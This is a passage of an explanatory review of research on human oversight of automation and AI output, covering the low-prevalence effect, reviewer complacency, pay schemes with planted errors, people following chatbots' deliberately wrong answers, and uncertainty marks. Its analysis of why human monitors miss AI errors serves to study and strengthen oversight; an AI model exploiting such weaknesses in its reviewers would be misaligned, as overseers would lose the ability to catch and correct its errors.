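The effect of rarity is clearer in a simpler task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage and asked whether each contained a tool. They varied how many of the pictures contained one. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

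| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

This is the low-prevalence effect. People missed a far larger share of the tools when tools were rare, although the pictures were no harder.

One reason is that people stop searching sooner. When most pictures contain nothing, they get used to answering "no" quickly, sometimes before they would typically have found a tool. The other reason is that they need more evidence before they answer "yes". This second change is partly rational. Suppose someone sees a shape that might be a tool. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, they should report it only if the shape is at least

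(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to appear when there is a tool as when there is none, where p is the share of pictures with a tool. If both mistakes are equally costly, this threshold is 1 when half of the pictures contain a tool, and 99 when 1% do. A person who ignored prevalence would raise a great many false alarms. But if missing a tool is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, as it might be with a weapon, the threshold at 1% goes back to 1, and the extra caution becomes a mistake.

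The effect has held up fairly well, though researchers disagree about its causes. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that people had often pressed "no" out of habit and realised it a moment later. Wolfe's group then found that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed test mammograms into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a batch where half showed cancer.

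Naito (2026) applies this finding to AI in *Flow-by-Flow*. If reviewers disproportionately miss rare errors, checking very accurate output could take more work than checking less accurate output. This seems likely, but it extends a finding about pictures to text. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a tool in a picture, but a reviewer may read a false sentence closely and still not notice anything wrong.

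The last column of the table is also a reason not to exaggerate the danger. When prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, the share of tools people missed almost doubled, but there were nine tenths fewer tools to find, so people missed far fewer in total. A more accurate machine would let more errors through only if the share missed grew faster than the error rate fell, or if people used the machine much more. In Naito's example of heavier use, if AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the share of harmful ones the agency approves, harmful approvals still rise by half.

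### When is it sensible to look away?

In papers published in 2000 (with Toshiyuki Inagaki) and 2003, the engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency", arguing that a missed failure does not show that someone monitored badly. People with several things to watch have to divide their attention, and they should look least often at whatever changes least. They should therefore seldom look at a reliable machine, so even an ideal observer will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, researchers would need to work out how often people ought to look and then show that they looked less often.

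In the gauge experiment, each failure stayed visible for ten seconds. If participants looked at the gauges at regular intervals and recognised every failure they saw, someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch a third of the failures. Catching 82% would take a look about every 12 seconds, or 50 looks per block instead of 20. On the more reliable schedule, with two failures per block, the 30 extra looks would catch about one more failure. Whether the extra looks are worthwhile depends on how much the other tasks suffer. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, so people who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

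Two results from the same experiment count against Moray's objection. The group with varying reliability caught far more failures but did no worse at the other tasks, so the constant group could apparently have watched more closely without doing much worse at those tasks. On the less reliable schedule, the same 30 extra looks would have caught more than three additional failures, so an ideal observer would have looked more often there, yet detection did not differ significantly between the two schedules. Both arguments rest on finding no difference in a small sample, so they weaken the objection but don't refute it.

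Eye movements would provide better evidence of why people miss failures. If people missed failures despite looking at the gauges as often as an ideal schedule requires, the problem would be recognising what they saw. If they looked too seldom, the problem would be how they divided their attention, and researchers could test whether they looked more often when missing a failure had worse consequences. An ideal observer would also check the gauges again soon after catching a failure, since the failure shows that the machine is less reliable than it seemed.

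Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came close to this kind of test. Engineering students operated a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded which ones the student checked. Students typically checked too few to confirm the diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more, but still not all of them. This is better evidence than a count of missed failures, but it compares students with someone who verifies everything, and Moray's ideal observer would also skip some checks if the aid was usually right.

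Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency mainly through attention and treats it as the combined result of the person, the situation and the automation. This is compatible with Moray's point that some of what researchers call complacency is probably sensible, though they can rarely tell from the experiments how much.

### Less effort with better AI

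In office work, people can put less effort into reviewing AI output when the AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés, some with recommendations from a more accurate algorithm than others. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations more readily and judged applicants less accurately. The experiment dates from 2022 and used a simple predictive model, but it is a rare case in which better AI led professionals to make worse decisions in their usual kind of work.

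*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found reduced effort. In its online fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI was confident. Overall, however, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to send the uncertain cases to people along with its prediction, although showing them the prediction added almost nothing. Reduced effort on confident cases therefore does little harm if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors, but it leaves nobody checking for the errors the AI makes when it is confident.

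### The price of vigilance

If people check less carefully because they rarely find errors, an employer could pay them to check. Bastani and Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this claim, which makes its assumptions easy to see.

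An AI's output is wrong with probability p. A worker reviews it with effort e, between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and corrects an error with probability q(e). The employer cannot observe effort. It can only observe whether the final output is correct, and pays R if so. The worker knows p and chooses the effort that maximises

R × [1 − p × (1 − q(e))] − c(e).

A little more effort raises the expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and costs the worker c′(e). The worker stops where the two are equal, so to obtain effort e the employer has to pay

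R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

As p shrinks, R grows in proportion to 1/p. The AI is almost always right, so a worker who does nothing is still paid for almost every task. Only a very large R makes the effort worthwhile for the few tasks the AI gets wrong.

Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, an example Yin and colleagues also use, and the employer wants an effort of 0.8. This effort costs the worker 0.32 per task.

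| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Errors caught per 1,000 tasks | Total pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 80 | 98 |
| 1% | 80 | 8 | 9,980 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.8 | 999,800 |

Each tenfold improvement in the AI makes catching an error about a hundred times as expensive. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of work by its own researchers Bastani and Cachon, a rational employer may respond by delaying the better AI, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or dropping the review and accepting occasional failures. Like Bansal and colleagues, the summary favours AI that fails predictably.

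More complicated pay rules do not remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on which outputs are correct, the amount needed still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. The minimum growth they prove is much slower, though. For a risk-neutral worker, it is proportional to log(1/p), which only triples when p falls from 10% to 0.1%.

The result depends on two assumptions about pay. The first is that pay cannot be negative. Without that limit, the employer in the last row could offer a flat 0.48 per task and fine the worker 800 for every missed error. The worker would make the same effort, and the average pay would just cover the cost of that effort. But one missed error would cancel the pay for about 1,700 tasks, and few people would accept such a job.

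Second, the employer pays for every correct output, whether or not the worker had to correct it. It could instead pay only when the worker corrects the AI. In the last row, a reward of 800 for each corrected error would produce the same effort for an average of only 0.64 per task. The employer would have to verify each correction, but there would be few. The drawback is that a worker would wait an average of 1,250 tasks between rewards.

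Yin and colleagues propose a steadier version, in which the employer deliberately plants errors in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of 16 produces an effort of 0.8, whatever the AI's own error rate. The average cost is again 0.64 per task, but the worker now earns a bonus about once in 25 tasks. In their simulations, a system built around planted errors cost 70–80% less than other ways of collecting data of the same quality. The simulated workers all behaved as the model assumes, so this is weak evidence of how real workers would respond.

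Planted errors may also help with the low-prevalence effect, because they make errors less rare. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The method works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If they are easier to spot, workers will learn to look for them and may not get better at finding the AI's own mistakes.

Unlike the worker in the model, some real reviewers check carefully out of professional pride or fear of blame. Real reviewers also don't know p. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers workers who misjudge an AI's capability, and argues that their beliefs help determine whether a better AI leads to better results. Reviewers who underestimate p because they overlook errors may make even less effort than the model predicts.

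### Measuring how many AI errors people catch

The most direct test would vary how often an AI errs, keep the type of errors the same, and count how many errors people catch. Recent experiments have tested parts of this. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether a school should close because of expected snow. As the title indicates, both the reliability of the automated forecasts and the type of error affected how people used them.

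*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* uses data from a 2026 experiment to examine whether people notice that a machine is getting worse. Participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose reliability dropped without warning. For each stretch of monitoring, the analysis estimates how far reliability had to fall before people had an even chance of reporting a failure. This measure is useful for AI systems that change with updates, since it shows how much worse a system could become before its users complained. A person could notice a small drop in reliability and still miss most individual errors, or catch many errors without concluding that the system had changed.

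Very rare errors take a long time to study. To see 100 errors, participants have to review 1,000 outputs at an error rate of 10%, but 100,000 at 0.1%, which would take almost 1,700 hours at one minute each. Experimenters therefore tend to use error rates far above those of the systems they want to learn about, even though Bailey and Scerbo found that people were much worse at monitoring when reliability was at realistic levels.

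## Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In the monitoring experiments, participants could see signs of a failure, such as a pointer drifting off centre. A chatbot usually explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, so users can find a mistake only by thinking about the content or looking the answer up. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested what people do with such answers.

### Reasoning questions with injected errors

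In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions of a kind that suggests a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. For 238 of them, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, along with a short explanation. Participants then typed their own answer and did not learn whether it was right.

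Participants with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they did not consult it.

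The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because people often think of the same wrong answers themselves. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which 455 people, working without help, gave the tempting wrong answer to 55% of such questions. If people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot would otherwise have been right as often as the group without one, wrong advice cut their accuracy from about 46% to 19%. Participants adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers from the chatbot, but on this assumption only about 27 of the 100 led to errors they would otherwise have avoided.

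Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, but average accuracy only from 46% to 51%. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice. In a later experiment, people reported their confidence after every question and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

People who reported more trust in AI used the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so following the chatbot may have increased the trust they reported. Those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less, but once they had consulted it, they were not detectably better at rejecting wrong answers. In a second experiment, trust again predicted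 following wrong answers, but intelligence did not. Jones and colleagues, whose chatbots argued for right or wrong answers, also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Self-reported expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no detectable protection.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their data show which answers people gave, but not how carefully they thought. The paper counts every adopted wrong answer as surrender, even if the person worked through the question, made the usual mistake and then saw that the chatbot had given the same answer.

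### Payment and immediate feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers if they were rewarded for accuracy and shown their mistakes. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they got right, and were told immediately whether each of their answers was right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot.

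| Measure | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice when they consulted the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice when they consulted the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right answers, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback made people more selective. They rejected wrong advice more often and correct advice slightly less often, so they had not just become more suspicious of AI. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

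Much of the improvement seems to have come from people thinking harder about the questions, since accuracy rose by 22 percentage points even without the chatbot. The accuracy gap between questions with right and wrong advice barely changed, falling from 38 points to 36. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them. This increase may be due to chance because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but the experiment provides no evidence that wrong advice became less harmful.

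Shaw and Nave varied payment and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Payment could change behaviour from the first question, whereas feedback could help only after people had made some mistakes. Comparing early and late questions would therefore give some evidence of each one's effect, but an experiment that varied only payment would give better evidence.

### Giving up "I don't know"

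Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when a chatbot offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, who had to give an answer, they could always say that they did not know or leave the answer blank.

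The researchers chose questions about details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. Its answers were almost always wrong. Newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but do not measure how often a chatbot gives them in everyday use.

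In Experiment 1, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Experiments 2 to 4 showed one of three stored wrong answers to anyone who asked. In Experiment 5, the advice appeared automatically. When there were stakes, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Stakes | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
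|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 | none | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 | none | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | none | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | none | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, participants almost stopped saying that they did not know. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, participants without stakes got 27.5% right on their own and 9.2% with AI, losing about two thirds of the right answers they would otherwise have given. In experiment 3, the only one that measured confidence, the average confidence of participants without stakes was 30 on a 100-point scale on their own and 76 with AI.

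Small stakes helped a little. In experiment 4, participants with AI and stakes were reminded of the stakes before every question. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people who had AI but no stakes. They also both answered correctly and said "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on "I don't know" answers, but none of the three experiments confirmed this. Payment without feedback can therefore change how people use a chatbot, which suggests that payment also contributed to Shaw and Nave's result.

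At these stakes, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 4, people without AI who chose to answer were right about 46% of the time, so they lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI lost about 36 cents. They would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time, but they did not know how poor the advice was.

### Abandoning a system after seeing it err

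Older research on algorithms seems to point the other way. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future predictions or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

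This is underreliance, and it cost participants money. It does not mean that people avoid algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that others often cite the 2015 paper for that claim, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. The 2019 title refers to the opposite tendency, preferring algorithmic to human judgment.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) followed people's reactions to errors over a longer series of questions. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with the AI's stated confidence. For each answer, they judged whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the AI had been right. Most of the questions rested on fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers and had to rely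 on the stated confidence.

The AI was normally right 70% of the time and stated higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong. For one group, it gave five confident wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, then went back to normal. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who had not seen the confident errors, and was worse at judging when the AI was right (78% against 89%). Five right answers with low stated confidence had a weaker effect.

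The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows average bets and correct judgments over the last 20 questions, and earnings from the 19th question onwards.

| Confident errors | Average bet | Correct judgments | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
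| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

One error had no statistically significant effect on people's bets. After five errors, people eventually relearned how to read the AI's confidence and judged its answers almost as well as people who had seen no errors, but they kept betting less. Someone who judges correctly 90% of the time gains 80% of the stake on average, so betting 1.5 cents less reduces the average gain by about 1.2 cents per question.

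Distrust also spread beyond the kind of question that had caused it. In another experiment, the AI made confident errors on either trivia or mathematics questions, but not both. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for the kind with the errors and by 0.53 cents for the other. People had noticed roughly where the AI failed, but overestimated how widely it failed. The screen labelled each question as trivia or mathematics, whereas users of a real chatbot would have to work out the type of question for themselves.

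### How much does feedback explain?

The participants who lost trust had seen that the system was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues revealed after every answer whether it was correct, and the forecasters in the 2015 experiments watched the algorithm make mistakes. People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment got no such feedback, and the procedure of the film experiments includes none. Someone who accepts a wrong answer and never finds out has no reason to trust the chatbot less.

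The experiments by Jones and colleagues are the best test of this explanation, because they varied feedback while keeping the rest of the task the same. In one of them, people could tell a consistently right chatbot from a consistently wrong one only with feedback. That experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that participants had answered correctly and confidently. Two earlier experiments, one with feedback and one without, ended with a question that participants were unsure about. The table shows how often the chatbot persuaded participants to change their answer.

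| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, participants followed all three chatbots about equally often, even though they estimated that the consistently right one made fewer false statements than the others. In some earlier conversations, they had resisted false arguments when they were confident of their own answer, but this did not make them more cautious later.

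Trust in the chatbot began high, and feedback mainly reduced it. In a fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, people who had disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation accepted its answer 83% of the time. After four conversations in which the chatbot had always been right, the rate was 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. If people already trust a chatbot, an experiment without feedback will mostly measure that initial trust.

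Even after feedback showed that the chatbot had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of unsure participants let it change their mind. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their first answer. Shaw and Nave's participants also followed most wrong answers despite feedback and payment.

One reason may be that people in the 2015 experiments had to choose whose future predictions would determine their pay, so choosing the algorithm meant accepting its future mistakes. A chatbot user can accept one answer and reject the next, which may make known errors easier to tolerate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly.

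Reliance also depends on the alternative. Someone who abandons a forecasting algorithm can turn to a human forecaster, but someone who rejects a chatbot's answer to a puzzle has to solve it alone, and may have consulted the chatbot because they couldn't. The chatbots in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also argued for their answers, whereas a forecast comes without an argument. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a one-line hint from the AI, people followed it much less often, regardless of the AI's track record.

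The fourth experiment, which included human advisers, gives some support to the claim that people judge machines more harshly than humans after a mistake. A chatbot that had been right half of the time persuaded 55% of people in the last conversation, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. The figures for human advisers were 45% and 51%, so mistakes hardly affected their influence. However, the human advisers had little influence to lose, and they often gave poor arguments even for right answers. The chatbot that had made mistakes was still at least as persuasive as the humans.

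### Is it reasonable to follow the chatbot?

People usually do well to follow a source that is usually right, even though it sometimes misleads them. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Following a wrong answer is a mistake in hindsight, but whether it was unreasonable depends on what the person could have known.

The participants may have been sensibly relying on what they believed was a good tool. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the chatbot was almost always wrong, but the participants did not know that. They may have had good experiences with chatbots, and the film questions looked like ordinary trivia. Without AI and stakes, their average confidence was only 30 out of 100. Someone that unsure who believes a chatbot is right 80% of the time should take its answer. The experiments do show the harm in relying on a chatbot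 when it doesn't have the right answer. As the researchers acknowledge, it remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. In that case, doing so would often be an improvement.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, copying every answer from the chatbot would have been right half of the time, slightly more often than the 46% people managed alone. Given how participants actually used it, the chatbot improved their results on average if its accuracy a satisfied

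71.0 × a + 31.5 × (1 − a) > 45.8,

which means an accuracy above about 36%. The chatbot could be less accurate than unaided people and still help, because participants rejected some of its wrong answers and would have got many of those questions wrong anyway.

That experiment nevertheless gives better evidence of avoidable mistakes than the film experiments, because participants could check the answers without any other source. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and together they cost $1.20, which is too much. If a check has an even chance of revealing an error, and finding one earns 20 cents, as in the third experiment, the rule for checking gives the value of a check. For someone who expects the chatbot to be wrong 5% of the time, it is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 cents, or 1.5 seconds of work at $12 an hour. At the true error rate of 50%, it is 5 cents, or 15 seconds.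 Someone who trusted the chatbot from past experience could reasonably skip the check at first, but feedback should have changed their mind. The increase in rejected wrong answers fits this account, although payment would also have encouraged checking.

The objection is weakest when people knew that the chatbot had been wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who had seen four wrong answers in a row should at least have stopped giving the chatbot's opinion extra weight. Most unsure participants still agreed with it, more often than chance would predict, although their exit ratings show they considered it unreliable.

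## Uncertainty marks and AI assistance for finding errors

Designers can try to make an AI system's errors easier to notice by highlighting doubtful passages, adding sources or giving people an AI assistant to help them judge. These aids are useful only if people reject more wrong output without rejecting much more correct output, so an experiment has to measure both.

### Comparing cars with an AI search tool

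In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) report a 2023 experiment in which 90 people chose vehicles for a delivery service. From each of five pairs of cars, they picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly and gave no links. The model usually handled the first four pairs well, but in the fifth it tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

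| Measure | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer about the fifth pair, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them asked again about a single car or measurement, so noticeability was close to zero. The other 24 chose correctly, but only because the tool had given them correct answers. Many of them had reworded the question or split it into simpler ones, while most of those who got a wrong answer to a single query had pasted in the whole question. People rated the AI tool's results as no less reliable than the search engine's.

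In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool that marked doubtful measurements for some of them. The marks were based on generation probability, the probability that the model assigns to each piece of text as it produces it. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, another also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw no marks. On the pair that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without marks, 53% with only red marks and 58% with both colours.

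Spatharioti and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from people who asked the tool again, although with only two cars to choose from, people could have picked the other one whenever they saw red, without checking anything. Among those in the marked groups who began by asking for a direct comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question about the previous pair, which the model had got right, and 15 of 31 did so about the difficult one. Without marks, only 2 of 19 did so for either pair. The marks therefore led people to check more often where checking was needed, although about half still did not.

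The researchers had made checking unusually rewarding. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so the red marks tended to fall on real errors and asking again produced the right number. In ordinary use, a model may assign a high probability to a wrong number, and asking again may produce the same error.

### Marks on computer code

Generation probability worked less well in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Thirty programmers each had ten minutes for each of three Python tasks, starting from faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex model. In one task the code had no marks, and in another the software highlighted the pieces with the lowest generation probability. In the third, it highlighted the pieces that other programmers had most often changed when they corrected the same code.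 Both kinds of marks covered about the same amount of text across the tasks.

| Measure | No marks | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Share of marked code that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers finished significantly faster with likely-edit marks than with low-probability marks, but the speed advantage of likely-edit marks over no marks was only borderline significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant. The time limit makes these results harder to interpret, since 70% of participants ran out of time without marks or with low-probability marks, compared with 44% with likely-edit marks.

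The programmers did not follow the marks blindly. Without marks, they changed 23% of the code that the low-probability marks would have covered, and highlighting that code made almost no difference. Highlighting the code they were likely to edit raised the share they changed from 47% to 65%.

A low generation probability often means that the model had several good options. A new variable could be given many names, so each name is improbable even though none is wrong. The low-probability marks fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", and not on obvious errors such as a wrong function name. One programmer called the many marks "noise" and ignored them all. The researchers in the car experiment marked only measurements, each of which has one right value. This probably made a low probability a better sign of error there, as did the way they had set up the queries.

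The likely-edit marks were a best case, because six programmers had already corrected each piece of code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a real tool could learn from its users' edits. But such a tool would learn to mark only the errors that users notice.

Highlighting also cannot mark code that is missing. In one task, the code lacked a special case, and three of the nine programmers with likely-edit marks overlooked this, compared with two of the eleven without marks. One programmer said they would assume that code without a highlight was fine. For such a programmer, highlighting that misses an error may be worse than no highlighting.

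### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Users can also look for signs of error in the answer itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. The participants distrusted answers that contradicted themselves and looked for sources to check the details.

The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions and prepared answers attributed to an invented model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations and sources both raised people's confidence and made them less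 likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately. Those three questions may have differed in other ways, so this result is less certain than the ones for explanations and sources. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will have fewer chances to notice errors from contradictions.

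### When a mark is worth heeding

A mark helps if it separates wrong outputs from right ones well enough to change what the user should do. Let p be the error rate, h the share of wrong outputs that carry a mark, and f the share of right outputs that carry one. The chance that a marked output is wrong is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

In the earlier example, a one-minute check finds 80% of errors and saves an hour when it finds one. At an error rate of 2%, just below the break-even rate of about 2.1%, a user without uncertainty marks should skip the check, and will lose an average of 1.2 minutes per use to errors. The table shows the results of checking only marked outputs.

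| Wrong outputs marked | Right outputs marked | Chance that a marked output is wrong | Time lost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.55 min |
| 80% | 60% | 2.6% | 1.04 min |
| 50% | 50% | 2% | 1.22 min |

The mark in the first row more than halves the time lost. The one in the second row flags just as many errors, but it appears on about 60% of all outputs and saves only ten seconds per use. Many users would ignore it, as the programmer did, and lose its benefit for the errors it flags. The mark in the last row is unrelated to errors, and the user would do better without it.

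The user also has to be able to find the error. If a check reveals only one error in ten, even the mark in the first row isn't worth heeding, because a check takes one minute and saves only 0.14 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.84 minutes on average. Checks are likely to miss most errors when the user has no other source and knows too little to judge the answer. A mark should therefore track real errors, be rare enough that people still pay attention to it, and point to something they can check.

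### Advice that hides the model's errors

An AI assistant that suggests answers gives people more information than an uncertainty mark does, but it can also pass on its own mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Participants decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or which statements about a culture were true.

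Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with a short reason for each. In a third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it had high confidence in and left the rest to the person. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

Overall accuracy was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. When the researchers had each model answer the items by itself, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them. People's accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they had its suggestions, while their accuracy on the items it got right rose by 7.3 percentage points. These two changes largely offset each other in the overall average. The table converts these percentages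 into correct answers per 1,000 items.

| Sonnet's own answer | Items | People right without help | People right with Sonnet's help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |

If the people are there to catch the model's errors, the second row matters most, and they caught 44% fewer errors with the assistance. The last row doesn't show this drop, so someone who looked only there would conclude that the assistance made little difference.

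Gemini's assistance improved average accuracy, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Per 1,000 items, people answered about 73 more correctly where Gemini was right and about 53 fewer where it was wrong. If missing one of the model's errors is more than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a correct answer, this assistance did more harm than good. In safety work, missed errors could easily be worse than that. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

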